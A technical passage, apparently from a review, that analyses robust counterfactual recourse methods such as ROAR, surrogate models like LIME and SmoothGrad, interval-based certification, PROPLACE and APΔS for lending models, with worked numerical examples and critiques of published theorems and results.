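The package also returns at most ten features unless the user asks for more. On data with 28 features, at least 18 would have a coefficient of zero, but a box-shaped uncertainty set still lets each of those coefficients change by up to α. If the 18 features are each one standard deviation from their averages and α = 0.1, they lower the worst-case score by 1.8 even though the surrogate doesn't use them. The user should either keep all the features or perturb only the coefficients of those selected.

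### Probabilities and logits

The most serious error when using LIME with ROAR is to treat LIME's output as a logit. In classification mode, LIME fits its linear model to the probability of approval, so the decision boundary is where the surrogate's output equals 0.5. ROAR takes a score, or logit, with the boundary at zero, and converts it to a probability. Applying this conversion to a value that is already a probability puts the boundary in the wrong place.

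In the one-feature example, the model gives the applicant a probability of 0.378, and the tangent to the probability curve is 0.378 + 0.470x. This reaches 0.5 at x = 0.26, close to the true boundary. But if ROAR treats the output as a score, the applicant's 0.378 is positive, so they appear already approved. With a radius of 0.1, the worst-case score at x0 is still 0.28, so a rejected applicant who has changed nothing passes the worst-case test. With the log loss and λ = 0.2, the search returns x0. With λ = 0.1, it returns 1.93, which is past the far end of the approved range, so the answer depends on λ and has little to do with the real boundary.

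A surrogate fitted to probabilities also has much smaller coefficients than one fitted to scores. The probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the score, so a weight of 0.4 on the score becomes at most 0.1 on the probability. A radius of 0.1, which Upadhyay and colleagues used for standardised features, can then reduce that weight to zero. If this happens to every feature and the average applicant is below the boundary, no robust counterfactual exists for the surrogate, even if the real model has many.

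The cleanest solution is to convert each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), before fitting, and to use LIME's regression mode, since its classification mode expects probabilities. Regression mode stores the coefficients twice, under the labels 0 and 1, and reverses their signs under 0, so the user needs the coefficients under 1.

Some tree ensembles output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose logits are infinite. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the logits within about ±4.6, although the limits chosen affect the fit. If a surrogate has already been fitted to probabilities, subtracting 0.5 from its intercept and then multiplying the whole function by 4 roughly converts it to logits. In the example this gives 1.88x − 0.49, close to the correct tangent of 2x − 0.5.

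The scale used in the published ROAR-LIME results is harder to establish. Upadhyay and colleagues report using LIME's default settings with logistic regression as the local model, which gives coefficients on the logit scale, as ROAR requires. But LIME passes probabilities to the local model, and scikit-learn's standard logistic regression accepts only class labels, so an implementation needs an extra conversion. Rounding the probabilities to approvals and rejections would make the code run, but it could also produce very large coefficients. If the real boundary is almost straight near the applicant, a line can separate the two groups perfectly, and only the penalty on large weights stops the coefficients from growing without limit. A fixed radius of 0.1 could then be so small relative to the coefficients that it offers almost no protection.

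The version of ROAR in robustx has no LIME step and supports only linear models. It treats w·x + b as a logit, converting it to a probability and back before computing the loss. A user who supplies a surrogate that predicts probabilities will therefore have the same problem, because the library will treat those probabilities as logits, but the result will be different. The library's outer step aims for a score of 1, which is an approval probability of 100% on the surrogate's scale. With the default settings, it would raise x to 1.35 in the one-feature example, more than four times the 0.293 needed.

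In *Roar reproduce*, the developer HashirA123 (2025) also had difficulty with the LIME step when reproducing ROAR. HashirA123 got acceptable validity for the linear model but at first had trouble finding counterfactuals for a neural network, and noted that LIME was the only difference between the two cases. After changes to data preparation and model training, the reproduction closely matched the paper's validity and cost on the German credit data for both types of model. The published results on that dataset can therefore be reproduced, but only with careful attention to details outside the min-max method.

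### Surrogates designed for better recourse

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to x0 many times and averages the gradients of the score at the resulting points. This average gives the surrogate's weights, and the user sets the intercept so that the surrogate matches the model at x0. With normally distributed noise, Stein's lemma implies that the average gradient approaches the slope of an unweighted linear fit to the same points. SmoothGrad and a LIME-style fit centred on x0 therefore estimate the same weights, but their random errors differ, and in the one-feature example SmoothGrad needs only 40% as many samples for the same accuracy. SmoothGrad requires gradients, which rules out tree ensembles.

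Another approach is to fit the surrogate where the counterfactual is likely to end up. Nguyen and colleagues use a sampling scheme of this kind:

1. Find the training cases nearest to x0 that the model approves.
2. Search along the line from x0 to each of them for the point where the decision changes.
3. Keep the boundary point closest to x0, and draw samples from a small ball around it.

In the example, the boundary point is 0.293 and the tangent there is 1.414x − 0.414. This surrogate has the right boundary even without a margin, and with α = 0.2 it gives a counterfactual of 0.506, where the true score is 0.26. However, its slope is flatter than that of the tangent at x0, so the search has to go further to obtain the same margin. Its counterfactuals therefore leave the approved range once the radius α exceeds 0.74, compared with 1.08 for the tangent at x0. Sampling near the boundary corrects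 the starting point of the search, but the search still needs a limit on how far x can move.

*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), by Bui and colleagues, builds the protection into the surrogate. The method labels samples near the boundary with the current model's decisions, then computes each group's mean and its covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. It then fits a linear boundary that allows for errors in the covariances. In a simplified example with one feature, suppose the rejected samples have a mean of 0, the approved ones have a mean of 0.6, and both have a standard deviation of 0.2. A boundary the same number of standard deviations from each mean lies at 0.30. Raising the rejected group's standard deviation to 0.3 moves the boundary to 0.36, which gives an applicant who just reaches it a margin of 0.06 over the old one. Jiang and colleagues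 report in their survey that even a non-robust search produced robust counterfactuals on such surrogates. This makes the min-max loop unnecessary, but the size of the margin depends on assumptions about the samples instead of a stated limit on weight changes.

*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action*, which Nguyen and others published in 2023, also treats the weights as uncertain but replaces the fixed set with probability distributions. Jiang and colleagues say it models possible updates with Gaussian mixtures, which combine several normal distributions over the model's parameters. One component could represent routine retraining and another a tighter lending policy. With a single component, suppose the slope and intercept of the tangent 2x − 0.5 vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score at 0.389 then averages 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.107, so the chance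 of rejection is 0.5%. This probability is easier to explain to an applicant than a radius, but it still describes the surrogate. Jiang and colleagues list the method's guarantee as limited to linear models.

Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, LINEX, aims to make explanations more stable. It fits linear models to several resampled neighbourhoods of the same applicant and adds them together, with a limit on the size of each model's coefficients. If a feature helps in one neighbourhood but hurts in another, the two contributions cancel and the feature drops out, whereas LIME would return an average. In their tests, LINEX approximated the original models about as closely as LIME and gave much more consistent explanations to similar people. It was not designed to withstand model updates, but its coefficients could replace LIME's in ROAR.

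### Robust Bayesian Recourse

Nguyen and colleagues abandon the linear surrogate and work directly with the labelled samples around the boundary point. For each possible x, they estimate the odds of rejection from the nearby samples:

[sum over rejected samples of exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2h²))] / [sum over approved samples of exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2h²))].

Here z is the position of a sample, ‖x − z‖ is its straight-line distance from x, and h sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. A low ratio means x lies among approved cases. Since the calculation uses only the model's decisions, it doesn't matter whether the model's outputs are expressed as probabilities or logits.

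The robust version is also a min-max problem, but the inner step perturbs the data instead of the weights. Each group of samples becomes a mixture of normal distributions. The inner step can alter each mixture up to a fixed Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The worst case brings rejected samples closer to x and pushes approved ones away. Suppose the model rejects samples at 0.1 and 0.2 and approves samples at 0.4 and 0.5. With h = 0.1, the ratio at x = 0.4 is 0.09. If every sample moves up by 0.05, the ratio rises to 0.31. The outer step looks for the x with the lowest worst-case ratio.

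The search also stays within a fixed distance of x0 or of the boundary point, which helps prevent the failure in the last row of the one-feature table. However, the limit on data movement has no simple relationship to changes in the model's weights, so a lender cannot set it by comparing the weights of past models.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with ROAR on LIME surrogates and on a variant called LIMELS, and describe its performance as competitive. Kayastha and colleagues' comparison helps to separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the optimiser. Their greedy algorithm, run on LIME surrogates of neural networks, matched or beat Robust Bayesian Recourse even when the surrogates were imperfect, except on the German credit data, where LIME fitted the network extremely poorly. On that dataset the greedy algorithm still reached high validity, but Robust Bayesian Recourse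 offered a better trade-off between validity and cost.

ROAR's optimiser also contributes to the weak results of ROAR-LIME. On networks trained on synthetic data, with a radius of 0.5, Kayastha and colleagues found that ROAR's worst-case price exceeded the reference value by 17.64, while the greedy algorithm's excess was close to zero. A user of ROAR-LIME should therefore first replace the gradient loop with an exact algorithm, then switch to a method without a linear surrogate if LIME fits the model badly.

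## Which guarantees are lost with a linear surrogate

In a footnote to their survey, Jiang and colleagues say that any method for linear models also works on non-linear models through a surrogate, but could lose its theoretical properties, which they do not list. Every theorem about linear models still holds for the surrogate g(x) = w·x + b. But the lender decides with its real model f, so each guarantee must also be shown to carry over from g to f, and it may not.

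According to the same survey, ROAR has no robustness guarantee even on linear models, because its gradient loop can stop at a counterfactual that fails in the worst case. The guarantees that can be lost are therefore those of the worst-case test and the exact algorithms, and two theorems by Upadhyay and colleagues about ROAR's objective and ordinary counterfactuals.

### Validity now and after an update

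When the lender's model is linear, a counterfactual that passes the worst-case test is also valid today, because the set of allowed changes includes δ = 0 (no change). With a surrogate, δ = 0 gives back the surrogate and not the lender's model f, so passing the test does not establish base validity. One query to f at the finished counterfactual, after any rounding, determines whether it is valid today.

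Worst-case validity is harder to recover. The test compares the score with the largest possible drop, α‖(x, 1)‖_q. Its proof assumes that every updated model has the score (w + δ)·x + b for some allowed δ, which is not true of an updated network.

Part of the guarantee still holds if a surrogate fitted to the updated model has coefficients within α of the old surrogate's and overstates the updated model's score at the counterfactual x by at most e. The updated model's score at x is then at least the old surrogate's worst-case score minus e, so x is safe if that worst-case score is at least e, instead of at least zero.

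In the one-feature example, the tangent 2x − 0.5 overstates the true score, 2x − x² − 0.5, by x². If an update changes only the slope and intercept of the linear part, the error stays at x². With a radius of 0.2, requiring the tangent's worst-case score to reach x² instead of zero raises the counterfactual from 0.389 to 0.568, the same value that repeated refitting gave.

A real lender doesn't know e in advance, but it can use its past models to estimate both e and how far the surrogate's coefficients will move. It would fit surrogates to successive models for the same applicants, reusing the same random samples, and record how far the coefficients moved and how large each new surrogate's error was on the old counterfactuals. These estimates are not a proof, because the next update may be larger or may make the model curve more sharply near x.

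### Global optimality

Kayastha et al. and Kyaw et al. prove their exact algorithms optimal for generalised linear models only. When applied to a linear surrogate, each algorithm still finds the exact optimum for the surrogate, but that optimum can be a poor solution for the original model. In the one-feature example, a radius of 1.1 led to a counterfactual six times as far from x0 as the nearest valid one, and the model did not give it the desired class.

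The proof for the greedy method does not hold for a neural network because it assumes that each unit of change in a feature adds the same amount to the worst-case score until the feature reaches zero. In a network, the gain from more income can depend on the applicant's debt and on how much the income has already risen. Shifting a little of the change from one feature to another may then raise the score at some points and lower it at others, so the best next step may not be part of the best overall solution.

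A bound on the surrogate's error limits how much worse its solution can be than the true optimum. The log loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of score. So if the surrogate's worst-case score is within e of the real one at every x in the search region, the surrogate and real objectives also differ by at most e at each x, and the real objective at the surrogate's solution is at most 2e above its minimum. But e is hard to determine, because doing so requires the real worst-case score, which the surrogate was meant to replace.

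A user can still look for evidence that the answer is not optimal by querying f along the line from x towards x0 to see whether a smaller change would also be approved today. If it would, the extra change is either a useful margin against model updates or wasted effort, and the user cannot tell which by querying only the current model.

### The bound on extra cost

Upadhyay and colleagues offer a bound on how much more a robust counterfactual costs than an ordinary one. Their Theorem 2 makes these assumptions:

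- The model is linear, the loss is the log loss, and the objective is convex in the counterfactual for a fixed δ.
- The data space has a finite diameter D, which is the largest L2 distance between any two points in it.
- The ordinary counterfactual x_n is a random draw from a data distribution with a finite mean.

Let x_r be the robust counterfactual and δ its worst weight change. With probability at least 1 − η,

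cost(x_r, x0) − cost(x_n, x0) ≤ (1/λ) · [ E[log(1 + exp(−(w + δ)·x_n))] / ‖w + δ‖ + D·√(log(1/η)/2) ].

E is the average over the data distribution. The probability is over the draw of x_n, not over model updates. The published formula is missing an opening bracket, so it is unclear whether 1/λ multiplies the last term, but the proof requires that it does.

The theorem's bound on the extra cost is uninformative at high confidence. If the cost is the L2 distance, no counterfactual in the data space can have a cost above D, so the extra cost can't exceed D either. Even without the factor 1/λ, the bound's last term exceeds D once the confidence 1 − η is above 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. At 95% confidence it is 1.22D. With the factor included and λ = 0.1, a value used in the paper's experiments, the term is 12.2D at 95% confidence and exceeds D at any confidence above 2%.

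The assumptions are doubtful too. Ordinary counterfactuals cluster at the decision boundary, so they are not typical draws from the data. The proof also divides the loss by ‖w + δ‖, which ROAR's objective does not do. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their real datasets do not meet all the assumptions, but they still compare ROAR's average cost with the theoretical limit at η = 0.05. For logistic regression, the cost stayed below the limit in five of six comparisons. On the small-business loans, for example, the average L1 cost was 3.14 against a limit of 51.45. The exception was the German credit data with costs learned from comparisons between features, where the average was 0.36 against a limit of 0.26.

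A simpler bound needs no probabilities. Since x_r has the lowest worst-case price of any point, its price is no higher than that of x_n. Rearranging this gives

cost(x_r, x0) − cost(x_n, x0) ≤ [worst-case loss at x_n − worst-case loss at x_r] / λ.

For the lender with weights (2, 1), intercept −4 and a box of radius 0.2, the ordinary counterfactual (1.5, 1) has a worst-case score of −0.70 and a loss of 1.10. The robust counterfactual for λ = 0.9 is (1.889, 1), which has a worst-case score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Its extra cost is 0.39, within the bound of 0.46.

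This version of the inequality still holds with a surrogate, because the cost depends on the features, not the model, and the comparison point can be any point, including the lowest-cost counterfactual on the lender's real network. It requires only that an exact algorithm has solved the surrogate's problem and that both losses come from the surrogate. The applicant's effort is therefore still limited, but it is no longer guaranteed to work. A user who has computed both counterfactuals can subtract their costs directly.

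### The chance that an ordinary counterfactual fails

Theorem 1 in the same paper, meant to show why robustness matters, gives a lower bound on the probability that an update invalidates an ordinary counterfactual. It assumes a linear model without an intercept, normally distributed data and a fixed weight change δ. It also treats the counterfactual as a random draw from the cases in that data that the current model approves.

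Write m and s for the mean and standard deviation of the current score over the data, and m′ and s′ for those of the updated score. For any β of at least 1, the published bound is (A − B)/2, where

A = √(2e/π) · (√(β − 1)/β) · exp(−βm²/(4s²)),

B = erfc(−m′/(√2·‖w + δ‖)).

Here e is the base of the natural logarithm, and erfc is the complementary error function, which measures the tails of a normal distribution. The theorem requires m/m′ ≥ s/s′ and A ≥ B.

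The formula gives a wrong result even for an update that changes nothing (δ = 0). Suppose the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the average score is two standard deviations below zero. With β = 1.08, the value that the proof recommends for normal data, A is 0.117 and B is 0.046. Both conditions hold, so the theorem implies that the update invalidates at least 3.6% of counterfactuals, although an unchanged model invalidates none. The error arises because the proof halves the exponent in a standard inequality for erfc. With 2 in place of 4 in the formula for A, A falls to 0.040, which is below B, so the theorem does not apply to this case.

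The idea behind the theorem is sound and needs far fewer assumptions than the theorem makes. If the current model approves a share p of some group and the updated model approves a smaller share p′, at least p − p′ of the group must have lost approval. For example, if approvals fall from 60% to 50%, at least 10% of the group has lost approval, which is at least one in six of those the old model approved. The proof derives this difference for normal data, where p and p′ are tail areas of the normal curve, but the proof gives it as the exact probability when it is only a lower limit.

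The published proof fails for a non-linear model, because a network's score is not normally distributed even when the features are. The comparison of approval rates still holds for networks and tree ensembles. A lender can compute it without a surrogate by running both models on the same applicants.

If the update approves as many people as before but different ones, p − p′ is zero and the bound is uninformative. The bound also describes typical approved cases, whereas counterfactuals that change the input as little as possible lie close to the decision boundary and are more likely to fail. To measure how often its advice fails, a lender has to run the updated model on the counterfactuals themselves.

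### Getting the same answer twice

For a fixed linear model, an exact algorithm with a fixed tie-breaking rule returns the same counterfactual on every run. LIME's random sampling changes the coefficients from run to run, so the algorithm solves a slightly different problem each time.

Small differences in the surrogate's coefficients can produce completely different advice. With a box uncertainty set, the greedy algorithm puts most or all of the change into the feature with the largest worst-case weight. Suppose the network's local slopes are 1.00 for income and 0.98 for savings, both features are positive, and sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coefficient. The difference between the two coefficients then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so savings will have the larger coefficient in about 39% of runs, and the applicant will be told to save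 more instead of earning more. Two applicants with identical data could therefore receive different advice.

Fixing the random seed makes the answer reproducible, which helps with audits and complaints, but it only repeats one arbitrary draw. A better check is to run the procedure with, say, 20 seeds and count how often each feature appears. If two features alternate, they are probably about equally good, and the lender can offer both options after checking each with the real model. Averaging the coefficients over the 20 fits would cut the random error to less than a quarter of its size, though in this example the procedure would still pick savings about one time in ten.

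### The radius now limits the wrong numbers

The losses described so far come from errors in the surrogate, and a better fit would reduce them. The most serious loss, which remains even if the surrogate matches the network perfectly, is that the radius no longer limits how far the lender's own weights may move, as it does for a linear model. With a surrogate, a radius of 0.1 limits how far the surrogate's coefficients may move, and the same change in the network's weights can move those coefficients by very different amounts.

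In a network with one hidden ReLU unit, which outputs zero unless its input is positive, the score for a positive x is v·w·x − 1, where w and v are the weights into and out of the unit. If w = 1 and v = 1, the slope is 1 and the lender approves any x of at least 1. If w = 10 and v = 0.1, the slope and every decision are the same.

If each of the two weights can move by up to 0.1 while the final −1 stays fixed, the (1, 1) network's weights can fall to (0.9, 0.9), which gives a slope of 0.81. The (10, 0.1) network's output weight can fall to 0, which makes the slope 0. Every applicant then scores −1, and no counterfactual survives.

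The surrogate has the coefficient 1 in both cases, and a radius of 0.1 lowers it to 0.9. The smallest x that passes the surrogate's test is therefore 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the surrogate certifies this counterfactual for both networks. Both certificates are wrong, because the worst update gives the point a score of −0.10 on the (1, 1) network, where x would have to be 1.23 to pass, and a score of −1 on the (10, 0.1) network.

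More queries would not help LIME distinguish the two networks, because they give the same output for every x. A network with weights (1000, 0.001) also makes the same decisions, but changing its second weight by 0.001 is enough to bring the slope to zero. Guaranteeing that a counterfactual will survive all weight changes within a given radius therefore requires access to the weights, not just the model's outputs.

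Upadhyay and colleagues describe δ as a change either to the model's parameters or to its gradients, and a surrogate's coefficients approximate the gradient near the applicant. A radius of 0.1 can therefore also mean that the local slopes may change by up to 0.1, which is a coherent assumption for any smooth model. But a lender then has to choose the radius by measuring how slopes changed in past updates. In the example, weight changes of 0.1 lower the slope by 0.19 for one network and 1.00 for the other, so a radius taken from the weights would be too small for both.

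### Prices on neural networks

Kyaw and colleagues ran the exact algorithms and ROAR on surrogates of neural networks with three hidden layers, then computed the worst-case price of each counterfactual. They did this once with LIME and once with SmoothGrad. The average prices were as follows, with the LIME result before the slash and the SmoothGrad result after it:

| Data | α | λ | Exact, L1 | ROAR, L1 | Greedy, L∞ | ROAR, L∞ |
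|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.60 / 1.62 | 1.61 / 1.62 | 65.5 / 64.6 | 64.3 / 61.4 |
| German credit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.33 / 1.29 | 1.41 / 1.42 | 64.0 / 60.5 | 62.7 / 62.0 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.25 / 4.23 | 4.51 / 4.50 | 83.9 / 84.9 | 87.0 / 85.3 |
| German credit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.71 / 3.75 | 4.03 / 3.97 | 84.7 / 85.5 | 90.7 / 92.9 |
| Small business | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.12 / 0.30 | 1.90 / 1.19 | 86.5 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 88.4 |
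| Small business | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.03 | 1.12 / 0.32 | 85.7 / 87.1 | 84.4 / 82.2 |
| Small business | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.17 / 2.91 | 5.73 / 5.37 | 94.6 / 98.3 | 100.9 / 97.0 |
| Small business | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.66 / 0.42 | 3.79 / 3.64 | 95.4 / 100.1 | 98.1 / 100.1 |

Under the L1 ball, the exact algorithm had the lowest average price in every setting, although no theorem guarantees this for networks. Its lead on the German credit data with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7 was under 1%, far less than the variation between test folds. Under the box, ROAR had a lower price than the greedy algorithm in four of the eight settings with LIME and in three with SmoothGrad. On logistic regression, where the optimality theorem applies, the greedy algorithm's average price was lower than ROAR's in every setting.

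Replacing LIME with SmoothGrad barely changes the price in most of the table, as Kyaw and colleagues conclude, but on the small-business loans with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the exact algorithm's price fell from 1.12 to 0.30. The variation between folds also fell, from 1.86 to 0.10, which suggests that LIME produced a bad surrogate in one or two of the five folds.

The box prices of 60 to 100 need an explanation. If the calculation perturbs the surrogate, a radius larger than the surrogates' coefficients cannot produce them, even though no change to the features could then help in the worst case. An exact algorithm can always return x0 unchanged, so its price on the surrogate is at most the worst-case loss at x0. A loss of 86 would require a worst-case score of about −86. On the same small-business data, with the same radii and values of λ, the greedy algorithm's prices for logistic regression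 were between 0.04 and 0.53, so these data and radii do not push a linear score near −86.

Kyaw and colleagues more likely perturbed the networks' own weights when they computed the prices. This is an inference from the numbers, but it fits the paper's definition of the uncertainty set as a ball around the original model's parameters. With hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, each network has at least 25,000 parameters. An L1 radius of 0.1 lets them change by 0.1 in total, whereas a box of the same radius lets them change by 2,500 or more.

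These changes compound from layer to layer. Suppose each of the 100 units in the second layer outputs 1. Raising every weight into the third layer by 0.1 adds 10 to the input of each of its 200 units. If those units are active and their output weights average zero, lowering every output weight by 0.1 then reduces the score by at least 200.

The highest prices also suggest that the software capped the loss. They stop just above 100, and the three that exceed 100 vary little between folds, as expected if each is a capped loss plus a small cost term. Kyaw and colleagues reused some code from Kayastha and colleagues, who trained their networks in PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose standard binary cross-entropy function never returns a loss above 100 for a single case. An average of 65 could then mean that about two-thirds of the applicants reached the cap while the rest had small losses.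 If so, the true prices are higher than the published ones, and the box columns mostly measure how often the attack on the weights succeeded.

Such prices are a poor guide to whether the advice is useful, because shifting every weight in a network by 0.5 in the most damaging direction produces a model that no lender would deploy. In the cost-validity trade-off on the small-business networks, no method reached 100% validity under the worst weights for each counterfactual. Yet the greedy algorithm for the box gave the best results on both the current model and a retrained one, despite box prices near 95.

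### The case for using a surrogate anyway

A surrogate needs only the model's outputs, so it works for tree ensembles and for lenders that buy scores from another company and can't see the weights. Methods that restore a guarantee for networks usually need full access to the parameters. Without a surrogate, many users would realistically get advice with no protection against changes in the model.

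Distance between weights is also a flawed measure of how much a model has changed, because the same distance can have different effects on networks that make identical decisions. The (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) networks are an example: a radius of 0.1 allows moderate changes to the first and ruinous changes to the second. Slopes don't depend on how a product is split between layers, so a lender can compare them across models, even models with different architectures. If a lender retrains from a new random starting point, the change in local slopes may well describe the update better than the change in weights.

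Users can also test candidates without trusting the surrogate by generating several with different radii and seeds, querying the real model at each, and discarding those it rejects. If the lender has older models or can train alternative ones, it can run the remaining candidates on those too and keep the one that requires the smallest change among those that enough of the models approve. The surrogate then only proposes candidates, so an error in its coefficients leads to some extra queries instead of giving an applicant false assurance.

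## Perturbing the network's own weights instead of a surrogate's

A lender that can read its network's weights can search directly for the most damaging change to them, without a surrogate. The radius α then limits changes to the same weights that retraining changes. Gradient ascent can miss the most damaging change, so proving that a counterfactual survives every allowed change requires a lower bound on its score over all of them.

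### Giving every weight a range

Under a box of radius α, each weight w can lie between w − α and w + α. Passing a counterfactual through the network with these ranges gives a range of values for each hidden unit, and then a range for the score. If the lowest score in that range is at least zero, every network in the box classifies the counterfactual as approved. In their work on interval abstractions, Jiang and colleagues call such a counterfactual Δ-robust, which means the same as worst-case valid.

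Their example is a network with two features and two hidden ReLU units, whose score is max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). An applicant at (1, 2) scores −1, and the counterfactual (2.1, 2) scores 0.1. Suppose each of the six weights can change by 0.05 and the intercepts stay at zero.

1. The first unit raises the score, so its lowest value matters: 0.95·2.1 − 0.05·2 = 1.895.
2. The second unit lowers the score, so its highest value matters: 0.05·2.1 + 1.05·2 = 2.205.
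3. The weights out of the two units are 1 and −1. The lowest score is therefore 0.95·1.895 − 1.05·2.205 = −0.515.

The counterfactual fails. If the second feature stays at 2, the lowest score is 0.85x₁ − 2.3, so the first feature has to reach 2.71 for that score to be positive. A linear surrogate with the same radius would certify 2.21, but the real network's lowest score there is −0.42.

The bound is safe because the ranges contain every value the units can take. In this example it is also exact, since each weight affects only one hidden unit's contribution and all the worst values can occur together. It is exact for any network with one hidden layer, as long as the uncertainty set is a box.

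In deeper networks the bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs 1, and an update can change this to anything between 0.9 and 1.1. One second-layer unit triples the output, another doubles it, and the score is the tripled value minus the doubled value minus 0.85. The score therefore equals the first-layer output minus 0.85, which is never below 0.05. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.35, because it combines the lowest tripled value, 2.7, with the highest doubled value, 2.2. These values cannot occur together, since the first-layer unit would have to output 0.9 and 1.1 at once. The applicant would have to make a larger change than necessary to satisfy this bound.

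An integer program avoids this error. It has one variable for each unit's value, which all later units share, and a binary variable for whether each ReLU is active. A solver then finds the lowest score. For a box the answer is exact, because a ReLU output v is never negative and its product with a weight ranges from (w − α)v to (w + α)v. Jiang and colleagues' published constraints also assume non-negative features, which suits their data because it is scaled to between 0 and 1. With standardised features, the two limits must swap wherever a feature is negative.

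Both versions can be too strict for other uncertainty sets, because Jiang and colleagues replace every norm ball with the box around it. In the two-unit example, robustness over an L1 ball of radius 0.05 requires the first feature to reach only 2.11, but the test would require 2.71.

### From a test to a search

The interval test checks a counterfactual but does not produce one. The simplest remedy is to run an ordinary search, test the result and, if it fails, search again while allowing a greater distance from the original input. How well this works depends heavily on the search method. On census data about adult incomes, Jiang and colleagues found that none of the final counterfactuals passed at the larger of their two radii when the search used gradient descent, while all of them passed when it used an integer program.

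Their second method, RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), starts from past cases:

1. Collect the training cases that the current network approves.
2. Test them in order of distance from x0 until one passes.
3. Optionally, move from that case towards x0 in steps of 5% of the distance, and keep the closest point that passes.

RNCE always finds a robust counterfactual if at least one training case passes the test. It doesn't guarantee the closest one, since it searches only the training cases and, optionally, points along one line.

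Jiang and colleagues compared these methods with ROAR on the income data, a reoffending dataset and two consumer credit datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. At the larger radius, RNCE and the repeated integer-programming search reached 100% worst-case validity on all four datasets. ROAR, which used a local surrogate here, reached 95% to 100%, but only by recommending much larger changes. The average L1 distance between its counterfactuals and the original inputs was 4 to 17 times that of the integer-programming search and 2 to 7 times that of RNCE.

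For 20 applicants, ROAR took 2 to 20 seconds, the integer-programming search 3 to 37 seconds and RNCE 48 to 671 seconds. RNCE slows down as the radius grows because more of the nearby cases fail, and each failure means solving another integer program.

### PROPLACE adds one damaging network at a time

PROPLACE, from the robust-optimisation paper by Jiang and colleagues, solves the constrained problem directly, within the region spanned by x0 and nearby training cases that pass the interval test. The procedure keeps a list of networks, which at first contains only the current one:

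1. Find the lowest-cost x in the region that every network on the list approves.
2. Find the allowed weights that give this x the lowest score.
3. If that score is at least zero, stop. Otherwise, add the network with those weights to the list and return to step 1.

In the two-unit example, with only the first feature free to change, step 1 first returns (2, 2). The worst weights lower its score to −0.60, so the search adds the network with those weights to the list. The next x is (2.71, 2), whose lowest score is zero, and the search ends after two rounds.

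ROAR's loop uses only the latest worst-case weights, so it can oscillate. PROPLACE keeps every damaging network it finds, so x cannot return to a point that has already failed.

When PROPLACE stops, x is valid for the whole box and has the lowest cost of any such point in the region. Any other point in the region that is valid for the whole box is also valid for every network on the list, so step 1 would have chosen that point if it had a lower cost than x. Step 1 has a solution as long as some training case passes the interval test.

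Jiang and colleagues also prove that the number of rounds is finite. They allow a small tolerance t in the score and assume that moving x by one unit changes the score by at most L. Any two points from different rounds must then be more than t/L apart, so at most (2rL/t + 1)^d of them fit in the region, where r is its radius and d is the number of features. With r = 1, L = 10, t = 0.01 and seven features, this limit is about 10²³ rounds, which is too large to be a useful estimate of the running time.

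The program printed for step 2 is not linear, because beyond the first layer it multiplies unknown weights by unknown unit values. An implementation should instead use the interval encoding described above, which avoids these products, and recover the damaging weights from the unit values in the solution.

In tests with 50 people from each of four datasets, every PROPLACE counterfactual was valid in the worst case, compared with 88% to 100% for ROAR. ROAR's counterfactuals were on average 1.9 to 6.1 times as far from the original inputs. PROPLACE's counterfactuals also looked more like real cases. They scored between 1.04 and 1.24 on a measure of how isolated a point is from the data, while ROAR's scored between 1.57 and 4.22. Values near 1 are normal on this measure, and those above 1.5 suggest an outlier. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far ROAR must move the inputs, because Jiang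 and colleagues tuned every method for the highest validity after retraining, which favours large changes.

The paper gives no run times. Each round adds another copy of the network to step 1, so a network with 40 hidden units adds 40 yes/no variables per round. In their survey, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PROPLACE needs more computation than ROAR. Turbal and colleagues could not run PROPLACE on Parkinson's disease data within their eight-hour limit per data split, which included tuning.

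### Testing random weight changes

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that deciding whether some network in a box rejects a counterfactual is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a network whose adjustable weights stand for true or false, so that finding weights that change the decision amounts to solving the puzzle. The difficulty comes from depth, since interval propagation is fast and exact for a single hidden layer.

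An NP-complete problem can still be manageable at moderate sizes. Better algorithms and hardware have made integer-programming solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026).

Marzari and colleagues' own method, APΔS, gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certain one. It draws n random networks from the box and passes the counterfactual only if it is valid for all of them. If the counterfactual were valid for less than a fraction R of the networks in the box, the chance of passing would be less than Rⁿ. For R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, that chance is about 0.1%. A pass therefore certifies, with 99.9% confidence, that the counterfactual is invalid for at most 0.5% of the networks in the box (the paper misprints this as 0.05, or 5%). To find the largest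 radius that passes, APΔS starts at 0.0001, doubles the radius until the counterfactual fails the test, then repeatedly halves the remaining interval.

The method needs only ordinary predictions from the altered networks, so it works for any architecture. Marzari and colleagues checked it on a small network, for which APΔS certified a radius of 0.115 with R = 90%. They then split the box into smaller boxes and applied interval bounds to each. About 92% proved safe and the rest were undecided, which is consistent with the certificate.

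A sampled certificate can miss the worst case by a wide margin, because random changes to individual weights mostly cancel out. In the earlier linear example with 28 standardised features and a radius of 0.1, the worst update in the box lowers the score by 2.9, but a random one typically moves it by only about 0.3. A counterfactual with a score of 1.2 would pass the sampling test more than nine times in ten, although the worst update would lower its score to −1.7.

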